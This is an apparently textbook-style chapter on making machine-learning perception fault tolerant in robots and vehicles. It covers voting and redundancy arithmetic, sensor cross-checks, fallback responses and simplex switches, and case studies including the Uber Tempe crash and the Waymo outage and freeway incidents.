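Some faults get past both the detector and its monitors. A camera frozen on a picture of the empty cell, for example, would pass both the appearance check and the box monitor. The camera should number each new image so that the controller can reject any image it has already received. The designer can also insert a black test image from time to time. If the appearance check doesn't reject it, the arm should stop until somebody repairs the check.

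## Combining several models, sensors and images

When the detector in the robot cell misses a person, a monitor can at best reject the picture. A second model, another kind of sensor or the next image might still reveal the person, unless it fails at the same time for the same reason. Redundancy helps less against recognition errors than against worn parts, because several models processing the same picture face the same difficulties.

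### Voting, recovery blocks and stacking

*On Misbehaviour and Fault Tolerance in Machine Learning Systems* (Myllyaho, Raatikainen and colleagues, 2021) describes how voting and recovery blocks, two patterns from traditional software, apply to learned models.

In voting, several models process the same picture and a short program counts their answers. It accepts an answer that at least k of the n models give, and rejects the picture if no answer gets that many votes. With k = 2 and n = 3, the program accepts "person" if the outputs are "person", "person" and "pallet", but rejects the picture if they are "person", "pallet" and "robot arm". If the outputs are numbers, the program can take the median. Distance estimates of 2.1, 2.2 and 7.0 m have a median of 2.2 m, whereas their average, 3.8 m, is far from all three.

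Weighted voting gives some models more influence. Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues (2025), in *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, weight each model by one minus its rate of accepted errors. If one model is wrong 1% of the time and two are wrong 10% of the time, the weights are 0.99, 0.90 and 0.90, so the two weaker models together outvote the best one. If there are only two possible answers, equally common, and the models err independently, the weight that minimises errors is ln((1 − e)/e), where e is a model's error rate. The weights are then 4.6, 2.2 and 2.2, so the best model outvotes the other two.

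Recovery blocks run the models one at a time:

1. Run the first model and check its answer, for example against a confidence threshold.
2. If the answer passes, accept it and stop.
3. Otherwise, run the next model on the same picture and check its answer.
4. If no model's answer passes, reject the picture.

This pattern reduces rejections but doesn't catch wrong answers that the first model gives with high confidence. Each later model can also add errors on the pictures that the first one rejected. Khokhar and colleagues therefore recommend starting with models that let few errors through, even if they reject often, and ending with models that seldom reject. Myllyaho and colleagues warn that a backup model may share the first one's defects or have worse ones.

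Stacking adds a further model that takes the other models' answers and confidence scores as input and produces the final answer. It can learn patterns that a simple vote count would miss, for example that one network's answer "pallet" is usually wrong when another network has low confidence. But the added model is also learned, so it can make mistakes too, especially when it receives a combination of outputs that never occurred in its training.

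Suppose each model in the robot cell takes 0.1 s and has its own processor, a judging model takes another 0.02 s, and counting votes takes almost no time.

| Pattern | Order of operations | Time for three models | Extra distance a person walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting, plain or weighted | All models at once, then the count | 0.1 s | None |
| Recovery blocks | One model after another until an answer passes | 0.1 to 0.3 s | Up to 32 cm |
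| Stacking | All models at once, then the judging model | 0.12 s | 3 cm |

The separation distance must allow for the slowest case, so recovery blocks need the full 32 cm even if the third model rarely runs. On a single shared processor, voting would take 0.3 s for every picture.

### The arithmetic of shared errors

If three models are each wrong on 1% of pictures, and their errors are independent, at least two of them are wrong together with a probability of

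3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298

A majority vote is therefore wrong on at most about 0.03% of pictures. The true figure may be lower, because if two models give different wrong answers, there is no majority and the system rejects the picture. On these assumptions, voting removes 97% of the errors.

Now suppose that the models share half of their errors. All three give the same wrong answer on 0.5% of pictures, and each model is also wrong on another 0.5% independently of the others. The vote is then wrong on 0.5% plus about 3 × 0.005², or 0.0075%, for a total of about 0.51%. Voting roughly halves the error rate instead of cutting it by a factor of more than 30. Adding models would not help much, because a hundred with the same shared weakness would still be wrong on 0.5% of pictures.

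Designers can measure how much of the expected benefit of redundancy they get. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) does this for majority votes among programs written by language models. It defines redundancy effectiveness as the gain from the vote divided by the gain expected if the programs failed independently. In one example, the vote lowered the error rate by 0.49 percentage points, while independent failures would have lowered it by 0.97, so the effectiveness is about 51%.

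A majority vote also treats all errors alike, which is wrong for the robot cell. If each of three detectors misses 1% of people, the controller could stop the arm whenever any one of them reports a person. The arm would then keep moving only if all three missed the person, which would happen one time in a million if their misses are independent. This rule causes more false stops. If each detector independently reports a nonexistent person in 1% of pictures, the arm would stop needlessly for nearly 3% of pictures.

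When the detectors share half of their misses, even this cautious rule misses 0.5% of people, barely less than the 0.51% missed under the majority rule. Compared with a single detector, it halves the misses but causes about three times as many false stops. It is therefore worth measuring the overlap before choosing the rule.

### How often vision models fail together

In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) measured shared errors in a driving simulator. They recorded 2,000 images with each of five cameras on the front of a simulated car, then compared running one detector on several cameras' images with running several detectors on the centre camera's image. They counted missed objects, wrong labels and false detections as errors, calculated the proportion of objects with a shared error in each image, and averaged it over all images.

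| Set-up | Errors shared by every detector or camera view |
|---|---|
| One detector, one camera | 19.4% |
| One detector, two cameras 30 cm apart | 15.5% |
| One detector, five cameras | 9.7% |
| Two detectors, one camera | 9.6% |
| Five detectors, one camera | 4.4% |

Adding one different detector helped as much as adding four more cameras. Still, the two detectors were wrong on the same objects much more often than chance would produce. Both were wrong on 9.6% of objects and at least one was wrong on 27.5%, so their average error rate was about 18.5%. If their errors were independent, both would have been wrong on only about 3.4%.

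Similar designs shared more errors. YOLOv8n shared errors with YOLOv5n on 15.6% of objects and with YOLOv11n on 14.5%; all three belong to the same family. FCOS and SSD, which have different architectures, shared errors on only 7.1%, the lowest of the 21 pairs. SSD had the lowest score of the five detectors in the main test, so a poor detector can still be useful in a combination if its errors are different.

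These figures assume that the system always picks the right detector when at least one is right. A real system needs a rule for combining the results. In the experiment, a program grouped boxes that had the same label and overlapped sufficiently. It then applied one of three rules, keeping a group if any detector contributed a box to it, if at least half did, or only if all did. Nagao and Machida scored the results by mean average precision, a common measure of detection quality on which 1 is perfect.

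The best single detector, RetinaNet, scored 0.588. Four detectors combined by the "at least half" rule scored 0.609, a very small improvement even though the four had few errors in common. Adding SSD as a fifth lowered the score to 0.559, and requiring all five to agree lowered it to 0.410. Voting only partly solves the separate problem of choosing the right answer when detectors disagree.

Combining the cameras made the score worse under every rule, probably partly because the evaluation used the centre camera's view as the reference, so a correct box from another camera could appear in the wrong place. A practical system would have to convert all the boxes to a common coordinate system before combining them.

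Repeated answers from the same model are even less independent. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) ran six vision-language models three times each on pictures that required them to follow paths and list colours in order. Each model's runs tended to succeed and fail on the same pictures, with agreement scores between 0.64 and 0.96, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. When two runs of a model both failed on a picture, they gave exactly the same wrong sequence of colours 41.7% to 74.3% of the time, depending on the model. A majority vote among the runs would accept many of these errors.

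People's mistakes differ more from those of models. *LAION-C* (2025) compared people's errors with those of vision models on distorted photographs and found agreement of only 0.15 to 0.45 on the same kind of scale. The comparison is rough because the two papers used different pictures and tasks, but it suggests that a person is a more independent check than a second run of the same model. In the robot cell, a person could look through the fence before a restart, but not in the half-second within which a moving arm has to stop.

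Where people are too slow, the designer has to make the models differ. Developers can use different designs, training data and development teams. Myllyaho and colleagues also mention adding a term to the training loss that rewards differences between models. None of these methods guarantees that the models will fail on different pictures, so the designer still has to count the pictures on which they all fail.

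### A test of fail-controlled classifiers

A fail-controlled classifier can reject an answer, and ideally it turns every wrong answer into a rejection while keeping all the right ones. Khokhar and colleagues describe nine architectures for building one. Five of them check a single model:

- A self-checking classifier produces its own measure of trust.
- A watchdog timer rejects answers that take unusually long or arrive unusually fast.
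- An input check looks for unfamiliar or damaged data.
- An output check applies a threshold to the confidence score.
- A safety wrapper can combine checks before, during and after the model runs.

The other four are recovery blocks, voting, weighted voting and stacking, all built from models that already have their own checks. The experiments covered seven of the nine. The researchers left out the timer because its results would depend on the hardware, and the self-checking classifier because widely used learning methods don't provide the measure it needs.

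For the image tests, the researchers used photographs of flowers, food, and faces with different expressions, all reduced to at most 96 by 96 pixels. The main networks were AlexNet, VGG11, InceptionV3 and DenseNet121, whose designs date from 2012 to 2016. Current recognisers are far more accurate, so the error rates are a poor guide to a new system's accuracy, although the patterns have not changed. The researchers rotated some test images, changed their colours, added noise or applied deliberate attacks. The paper says in one place that they altered 40% of the test images and in another that unfamiliar images made up 20% of the test set.

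The best result on images came from a safety wrapper around VGG11, which rejected 89.61% of the wrong answers about facial expressions. Such wrappers also reject many right answers. On the flower images, about 60% of the answers that the wrappers and output checks rejected were right when AlexNet was the main network, and about 70% were right with DenseNet.

An earlier paper with the same main title gives a fuller account of one such case. Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues, in *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, put a safety wrapper around AlexNet and tested it on a collection of small everyday photographs:

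| | Without the wrapper | With the wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 59.2% | 33.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 40.8% | 13.9% |
| Answers rejected | 0% | 52.4% |

The wrapper rejected about two-thirds of the wrong answers and more than two-fifths of the right ones. Of the answers it accepted, 29% were still wrong. Rejecting the same number at random would have left 41% wrong, so the checks partly separated right answers from wrong ones, but not nearly well enough to control a machine.

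Plain voting left the fewest errors of all the architectures, both on images and on tables of machine and network data. For images, the three voters were DenseNet with an input check, InceptionV3 with an output check, and AlexNet with both. Voting also produced many rejections, because the voters could disagree or reject.

A chain of recovery blocks ending in a model that seldom rejects behaved much like DenseNet alone, with few rejections and many errors. Stacking did poorly on images but increased the number of right answers on the machine and network data. This was because those data had only two classes, normal and abnormal, and the judging model learned that a rejection usually meant "abnormal". With many classes, a rejection doesn't indicate which label is right.

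The image results also show that the two networks' remaining errors largely overlapped. With an output check, DenseNet still gave wrong answers on 5.1% of images and InceptionV3 on 6.5%. Both were wrong on about 4%, whereas independent errors would have coincided on about 0.3%. Khokhar and colleagues call the overlap very low, which is true as a share of all images, but it includes roughly four-fifths of DenseNet's remaining errors. Confidence thresholds probably filter out the doubtful answers first and leave the images that both networks misclassify with high confidence.

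A system that can tolerate many rejections would do better with the output check or a vote than with the input check. The paper closes by recommending the input check for such systems, and recovery blocks where accuracy matters most. But on images, the input check around DenseNet rejected only 3.2% of answers on average and left errors on 18.1% of images. An output check on the same network rejected 32.7% and left errors on 5.1%.

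In another table in the paper, the same input check rejected between 83% and 99% of the altered images. If a fifth of the test images were altered, those rejections alone would be about 18% of all images, so the 3.2% figure can't come from the same test conditions. The researchers have published their code, and a designer considering an input check should run it on images from the intended site before relying on either figure.

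### Cross-checks with lidar and radar

A different kind of sensor can escape some of the errors that cameras share. Lidar measures distance with laser light, and radar does so with radio waves. Neither needs daylight, and both can detect an obstacle without recognising it. A cross-check compares their measurements with the camera's detections:

1. Convert the measurements from all sensors to the same coordinates and the same moment.
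2. Match each object that the camera's detector reports with nearby lidar or radar measurements.
3. Compare the position, size and speed of the matched objects.
4. Flag every object that only one sensor reports.

The conversion in step 1 can misplace objects. If the lidar's data is 0.1 s older than the camera's, a walking person appears 16 cm from their position in the image. A bump to the camera's bracket can shift every object at once. The designer has to allow for such differences when matching, but if the allowance is too large, a person may be matched with the pallet next to them.

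Sometimes the second sensor doesn't need a recogniser. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a mobile robot in a factory that compares its braking distance with the distance to any obstacle a laser senses. This rule works badly on the road, where a car should stop for a pedestrian but may only need to slow slightly for another vehicle. The car can't tell the two apart from a simple laser signal, and stopping for everything would make it almost unusable.

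A cross-check between sensors can confirm that something is there, but usually not what it is. If the camera's detector labels a crouching worker as a pallet and the lidar measures an object of about that size in the same place, the readings match even though the label is wrong. Both sensors can also fail to detect somebody hidden behind a stack of crates, so the floor may not be empty even when neither detects anything.

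Suppose the camera's detector misses one person in 100 and a laser scanner misses one in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both will miss one person in 100,000. But if the crates block both views of one person in 5,000, that alone causes 20 times as many joint misses. Moving the scanner to the other side of the cell would then help more than buying a better one.

In the robot cell, either sensor should be able to stop the arm, and neither should be able to cancel the other's stop, even if that means the arm stops for every pallet.

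### Confirmation over successive images

Successive images also provide redundancy, because a detector that misses a person in one image may find them in the next. Designers often use successive images to filter out false detections instead, by requiring several detections before the machine reacts.

In the robot cell, waiting for four more images after the first sighting would take 0.4 s, during which the person could walk another 0.64 m. The detector would also have to find the person in all five images, and any miss would restart the count. If it finds them in 90% of images, independently each time, it has a 59% chance of finding them in all five and a 99.999% chance of finding them in at least one.

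One sighting should therefore stop the arm, and only a run of clear images should release it. The controller can do this with a counter:

1. If an image shows a person, or the system rejects the image, stop the arm and set the counter to zero.
2. If the system accepts the image as clear, add one to the counter.
3. Let the arm move only when the counter has reached ten.

At ten images a second, the arm stays still for at least one second after each sighting. If the detector reports a nonexistent person in one image out of 1,000, the arm stops about every 100 seconds and loses roughly 1% of its working time. At one in 100, it loses about 10%. At that rate, reducing false alarms is better than shortening the count, because a shorter count gives the detector fewer chances to find a real person.

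Successive images are nearly identical, so the detector tends to make the same errors in each. If it missed a person in 10% of images and its errors were independent, it would miss them ten times in a row only once in 10 billion attempts. But a worker kneeling motionless behind a pallet may be missed in all ten images. If this happens with one in 100 people who enter the cell, checking a hundred images instead of ten won't change that figure as long as the worker doesn't move.

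The system needs a memory that lasts longer than the count. A tracker links detections of the same object in successive images and records its path. If the record shows somebody walking in and nobody walking out, the arm should stay still even when the floor looks empty, because the recogniser may have missed the person. This works only if the tracker keeps the record when the recogniser reclassifies the object.

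### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car with Uber's automated driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US board that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the system had recorded. The car had a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras for automated driving, and the system reported no sensor failure on that trip.

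The radar detected the woman 5.6 s before the impact, when the car was more than 100 m away and travelling at 44 mph. A car at that speed needs about 28 m to stop when braking at 7 m/s², the strongest braking the system allowed. The system had plenty of time to stop the car, but it didn't predict that she would cross the car's path.

The system predicted an object's path from its label and its earlier positions. It normally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. An object labelled "other" had no expected direction, so the system treated it as stationary. Whenever the label changed, the system stopped using the object's earlier positions and began again.

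| Time before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along that lane and stationary, alternating |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 s | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
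| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Some of these labels were understandable, since she was pushing a bicycle. Her successive positions would probably have shown that she was moving across the road, however the system labelled her, but it discarded her earlier positions each time it changed the label. The system never labelled her as a pedestrian, which the NTSB traces to a design that did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

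The system recognised the emergency only 1.2 s before the impact, when the car was about 22 m from the woman and needed about 27 m to stop. The system then delayed braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay because it was worried about false alarms, and the delay was meant to give the system time to verify the hazard and the operator time to take over. The car travelled about 19 m in that second, and it hit the woman at 39 mph.

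Volvo had also equipped the car with automatic emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber said that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might have interfered with each other, and that the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, which assumed ideal sensors, its braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The NTSB concluded that switching off Volvo's system had removed a layer of redundancy.

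Uber later changed its software to keep an object's tracking history when the label changes, and to brake as hard as the system allows even when braking can't prevent a collision but can make it less severe. It also made Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking available during automated driving.

The robot cell's tracker should likewise follow objects by their position and movement and store the labels separately. If the detector labels a tracked object "person" in any image, the controller should treat it as a person until it leaves the cell. The detector may label a worker "pallet" if they walk in and then crouch, but the arm will stay still.

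## Designing what happens after a rejection

When a check rejects an answer, the machine is usually still moving and has just lost information it was relying on. Ferreira and colleagues found that most studies of monitors cover only a simple alert, not how the machine should respond to it. Both people's safety and the machine's usefulness depend on that response.

### Seven responses, from mild to severe

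The times below are illustrative and apply to the robot cell.

| Response | Time needed | What must still work |
|---|---|---|
| Take another image | 0.2 s | The camera and detector, and the cause must be brief |
| Use another sensor | Almost none if it is already running | The second sensor and its alignment with the camera |
| Give a broader class | Almost none | The recogniser's choice between broad classes |
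| Assume the worst plausible case | Almost none | Reliable limits on what is plausible |
| Slow to half speed | 0.4 s | The link to the arm, its brakes and its speed sensor |
| Hand over to a person | Seconds to minutes | A display or network, an attentive person, and a machine that stays safe meanwhile |
| Stop | 0.7 s | The link and the brakes, in a place where stopping is safe |

Taking another image helps if a flash from a welding torch caused the rejection, but not if the lens is dirty. Software can also try to repair the rejected image. Ferreira and colleagues list networks that remove fog, noise or water drops, and others that fill in damaged pixels. Filling in pixels is risky in the robot cell, because a network that fills a gap with what is usually there may show bare floor where a worker is standing.

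If the detector cannot tell whether something is a pallet or a crate, a broader class such as "object" is enough. But if it could be a pallet or a person, the controller has to assume the worst and treat it as a person.

The machine does not have to work through the list in order. It can try a milder response only if it would still have time to stop if that response failed. After a rejection, that time is counted from the last accepted image, because somebody may have crossed the boundary just after it. The robot cell has no spare time because its boundary allows for exactly the 0.9 s that detection and braking take. Trying again before braking would require another 0.2 s and 32 cm more floor space.

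The arm can avoid this delay by braking while the camera tries again:

1. At the first rejection, start braking.
2. If the system accepts either of the next two images as clear, let the arm continue at half speed.
3. If it rejects both, keep braking until the arm is stationary.
4. Return to full speed after ten clear images in a row.

At a constant braking rate, the arm takes 0.3 s to slow to half speed, and both new answers arrive before then. If the system rejects them, the arm stops as early as it would have if ordered to stop immediately. If the system detects a person, it still stops the arm outright.

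This rule stops the arm less often than a counter that stops it at every rejection. Suppose the checks reject one image in five, independently each time. Stopping at every rejection would halt the arm about twice a second, whereas waiting for three in a row would halt it about every 16 s. The arm would still spend most of its time at half speed, and it would halt more often in practice because real rejections tend to come in runs, so no fallback can make up for checks that reject that many images.

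### The simplex pattern

The simplex pattern is a standard way for engineers to use a high-performance controller that they cannot fully verify. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) describes how, in this pattern, a verified baseline controller takes over when safety conditions are threatened. The switch has to happen while the baseline controller can still bring the machine to safety.

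A mobile factory robot might have a complex controller that plans fast routes and a baseline controller that only brakes. At 2 m/s, braking at 2 m/s² takes 1 m. If the switch checks a laser's distance reading every 0.1 s, the robot can travel another 0.2 m between checks, so the switch must trigger braking when an obstacle is 1.2 m away, plus an allowance for the switch's reaction time. Neither the switch nor the baseline controller has learned components, and the robot stops short of any stationary obstacle that the laser detects, however bad the route planner is.

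Only the planning is suspect in this example, but with a recogniser the measurement itself is suspect. If a car's detector misses a pedestrian, nothing triggers the switch, and even if it did switch, a baseline controller using the same detector would steer as if the road were empty. Ferreira and colleagues consider simplex highly valuable for perception but hard to apply, because in many practical settings nobody knows how to build a simple controller that works without a learned model to interpret the scene.

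One solution is to have the switch use a simpler check than the recogniser's. The robot cell's laser scanner, for example, stops the arm without distinguishing workers from pallets. Another is to make slow movement the default, so that the arm speeds up only when the scanner measures an empty floor and the system has just accepted a clear image. These solutions are rarely practical for a car on a busy street.

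A simplex switch also guards only against the problems it monitors. Tsai and Hariri ran 108 simulated drives per method with faulty high-level commands, such as skipping a required checkpoint or entering a restricted area. The car completed about 44% of its missions with or without a simplex switch, because the switch checked only for the risk of hitting something or leaving the road, and the faulty commands created neither risk. A monitor that predicted whether the mission could still succeed raised the completion rate to 73%. The researchers chose faults that a collision check would miss, so the result is weak evidence of how well simplex prevents crashes. But the same switch could also miss a robotaxi driving smoothly through a closed lane.

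### Acting on a more cautious value

When a recogniser outputs a number, the controller can often use a safer number instead. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (Groß, Adler and colleagues, 2022) describes four ways to do this, using the example of two commercial vehicles driving close together. The follower needs enough distance to stop if the leader brakes hard. A learned model estimates the leader's road friction, and an estimate that is too low is dangerous because the leader could stop sooner than expected. Without the model, the follower has to assume the highest possible friction, 1.1.

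- An uncertainty supervisor receives the estimate and the probability that it is too low. If the probability exceeds a fixed limit, the supervisor substitutes 1.1.
- An adaptive uncertainty supervisor works the same way, but its limit depends on the situation. It could be looser at very low speed, where a collision would do less harm.
- A safety margin selector receives the probability for every possible friction value, and picks the lowest value that meets a fixed limit.
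- An adaptive safety margin selector does this with a limit that depends on the situation.

Suppose the model estimates a friction of 0.80 on a dry road, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 0.02. The margin selector adds 4.75 standard deviations and uses 0.895, so that the probability of the true friction being higher is one in a million. At 70 km/h, the leader would need at least 21.5 m to stop with that friction, compared with 17.5 m with a friction of 1.1, so the follower can drive 4 m closer. If the standard deviation were 0.075, the selector would get 1.16, which is above the physical maximum, and the follower would have to assume the worst case again.

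Groß and colleagues simulated speeds of 60 to 80 km/h in a mixture of weather, with a follower that reacts in 0.1 s:

| Method | Average distance required |
|---|---|
| Worst case at all times | 14.7 m |
| One uncertainty figure, fixed in advance | 13.7 m |
| Uncertainty supervisor | 12.6 m |
| Adaptive uncertainty supervisor | 12.3 m |
| Safety margin selector | 10.6 m |
| Adaptive safety margin selector | 10.4 m |

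The best pattern saved 4.3 m, or 29% of the distance. With a reaction time of 0.8 s, the distance was 33.4 m, so the same saving was 13%. Most of the benefit came from using the whole range of probabilities. Adapting the limit saved the margin selector only about 0.3 m, and even that depends on the simulation's generous assumption that ten times as much uncertainty is acceptable whenever a driver is supervising. Groß and colleagues also cite a warning in ISO 26262 against dividing situations so finely that the required level of protection drops inappropriately.

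The friction estimates came from assumed normal distributions, not a trained model, so the table is useful for comparing the patterns but not for predicting savings on a real road.

In the robot cell, a margin selector could handle the position of a detected person. If the detector estimates that someone is 2.0 m from the arm, with a standard deviation of 10 cm, the controller would act as if they were 1.52 m away. This method does not help when the detector misses a person.

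### Correcting perception in cruise control

Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, built a system that acts on the worst plausible case and tested it in a driving simulator. The simulated car had to stay in its lane and keep its distance from the car in front. Two learned models, one for vehicles and one for lane markings, worked with a depth camera to estimate the gap to the car in front, the offset from the lane's centre and the heading. The correction needs some preparation:

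1. Drive with a safe controller for three hours, on three roads and in 20 kinds of weather, and record 5,000 pairs of true and estimated states.
2. Train a second network to take an estimate and return true states that could have produced it. The weights of this network vary randomly within learned limits, so repeated runs give a set of different answers.

While the car drives, the system then does the following:

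1. Run the second network several times on the current estimate to get a set of possible states.
2. Keep only those from which a controller with perfect perception could still keep the car safe.
3. Choose the riskiest of them, meaning the one closest to a collision, to the edge of the lane or to facing sideways.
4. Give that state to the original controller as if it were the true one.

If the estimated gap is 20 m and the possible gaps run from 14 to 23 m, the car brakes as if the gap were 14 m.

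Miao and colleagues prove that the car stays safe under certain conditions, mainly that the set always contains the true state and that any action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one. The second condition is easier to accept for braking than for steering. Braking hard enough for a 14 m gap is also enough for a 20 m gap, but a turn that keeps a car at the left edge of the lane from leaving it could push a car near the right edge out.

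The test covered 54 scenarios, combining three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. When the controllers were given the true state, the car was safe in all 54, so the controllers were adequate. With learned perception, it was safe only in the nine scenarios with clear skies. In the other 45, which had varying amounts of fog and rain, it hit the car in front or left its lane. The correction kept it safe in 33 of those 45, or 73%, and trips took only 2.8% longer on average than with perfect perception.

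In the logs of the other 12 scenarios, Miao and colleagues found moments when the true state lay outside the set. On data held back from training, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time, so the proof did not cover about one estimate in 11. The network had learned the limits of perception from 5,000 examples, and its estimates of those limits could be wrong, as could the detector's readings of the road.

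The steering rule also seems to have mattered. The three controllers differed only in how they steered, and nine of the 12 failures occurred with one of them, a version of the common Pure Pursuit method. With the simplest steering rule, the correction worked in all 15 bad-weather scenarios. A designer should therefore test a correction together with the controller that will use it.

### When stopping is dangerous

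A robot arm bolted to the floor can usually stop safely. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, points out that stopping immediately can be dangerous for a robot that is balancing, supporting a person or holding something hot. Such a robot may need to put down its load or back away first, so it has to keep enough power and working sensors in reserve to do that.

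An aircraft on its final approach cannot stop when a monitor rejects the runway detector's answer, but it can follow satellite navigation and motion sensors while the system tries again. Suppose the rejection comes at a height of 100 m, with the aircraft descending at 3.6 m/s. If the rule is to climb away unless the system has accepted an image by 60 m, the system has about 11 s to do so. Climbing away at the first rejected image would be impractical, because the three monitors in the runway experiment together rejected about 41% of the test images.

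The climb also uses fuel. If each new approach takes 15 minutes and the aircraft has fuel for 45, the crew can make at most three, and fewer if they need fuel to reach another airport. The fog that caused the rejection will probably still be there on the next attempt, so a second approach makes sense only if the crew has another way to find the runway.

A driverless car can stop, but it may then block other people. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark. Waymo had designed its driverless taxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but the cars sometimes also sent requests to remote employees to confirm that it was safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog and some cars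 waited in the road for an answer.

*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials, citing Waymo's data, counted nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, says people had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. At least three cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the outage.

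Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, notes that some of the stalled robotaxis were also blocking others, so somebody may have had to free particular cars first. That is difficult if the cars and their remote helpers treat each vehicle as independent. Although one car waiting at a junction is a minor nuisance, hundreds following the same rule can block traffic across a district. A fallback for a fleet therefore needs a limit on how many vehicles may use it in one area, and somewhere off the road for the rest to go.

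Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the incident did not look like a software failure in the cars themselves, and called it an "operational management failure". The cars had recognised the dark signals, so a better recogniser would not have helped much. Waymo instead changed the response. During a regional power cut, it can now send instructions to the whole fleet, and the cars can cross dark junctions without requesting confirmation.

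### The freeway suspension of November 2026

Waymo's trouble with roadworks is harder to diagnose. On May 18, 2026, seven of its cars drove between cones into closed freeway lanes near San Francisco. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, attributes this to wrongly giving priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". Better recognition would address only the second fault, because a car that recognises the cones and enters anyway to avoid something else needs a different order of priorities.

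The June software update addressed both and added a graded response, in which the car slows down when it detects that it may be in a construction zone. Waymo began returning to freeways on June 25.

The incidents continued. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that on November 5 three cars entered an active construction zone on a California freeway, and that the next day another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports that 11 cars had entered closed lanes since October 1. Three of them did so on November 9, three days after Waymo had narrowed its operating domain to reduce its cars' exposure to closures.

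California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on November 11, and Waymo suspended commercial freeway rides in all its markets the same day. Waymo says the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries. On November 19 it filed two recalls, one for closed lanes and one for manually directed traffic, covering all of its driverless cars. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of cars at 4,488. When the closed-lane recall became public, Waymo was still working on the remedy.

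Engineers can separate the two kinds of fault by replaying a recorded drive in simulation with the correct labels entered by hand. If the simulated car still enters the closed lane, better recognition will not solve the problem. Miao and colleagues used a similar method when they gave their controllers the true state.

Failing to recognise the situation is the worse failure for a fallback, because a fallback starts only when something triggers it. In the power cut the cars stopped too readily, while on the freeways some kept going with no sign that they had detected any uncertainty about whether the lane was open. Making the cars stop more readily would have made things worse in the power cut, and it would not have helped a car that had detected nothing wrong.

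### Handing over to a person

A handover works only if the person has enough time. The one second that Uber's system gave its operator in Tempe was far too short. At 30 m/s, a driver who needs 8 s to look up, understand the situation and act will travel 240 m in that time. If the car's camera can recognise hazards 150 m ahead, a request made only when a hazard appears comes too late. Handing over to a driver therefore suits events that the car can predict, such as leaving its mapped area, and the car must still be able to slow down by itself if nobody responds.

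According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, a handover should tell the person the machine's current state, the detected hazard, the task in progress, the system's limitations, the available actions and the time left. It should also record who had control and whether the other party accepted it, because otherwise each may expect the other to act. In the robot cell, the restart screen could show the rejected image with the doubtful area marked, and the arm could stay still until a named person has responded.

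Even with time and information, people tend to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly, which is called automation bias. This bias is probably strongest when the machine is usually right, because the reviewer has seen hundreds of correct answers since the last mistake. In the Baltimore County case, reviewers at the software company confirmed the false gun alert, although nobody has shown that automation bias was the reason. To reduce this bias, a designer can ask reviewers for their own judgement before showing them the machine's answer. The designer can also occasionally add pictures with known answers to test whether reviewers are still checking.

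A handover to people can fail when the workload is too high, even if each decision is easy. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) explains that Waymo's remote staff answer questions from the cars. Suppose 20 such employees each need 30 s per question, so together they can answer 40 a minute. At 30 questions a minute, there is hardly any queue. At 60 a minute, the queue grows by 20 every minute, and after half an hour a new question has to wait 15 minutes. Staffing based on an average day may therefore be inadequate on a day when every car meets the same problem.

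During the power cut, San Francisco's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and emergency personnel once spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks. An event that makes cars request help can therefore also cut them off from it. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote operators it has for each car.

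Rules that California approved in April 2026 require companies to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds and allow officials to order a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*.

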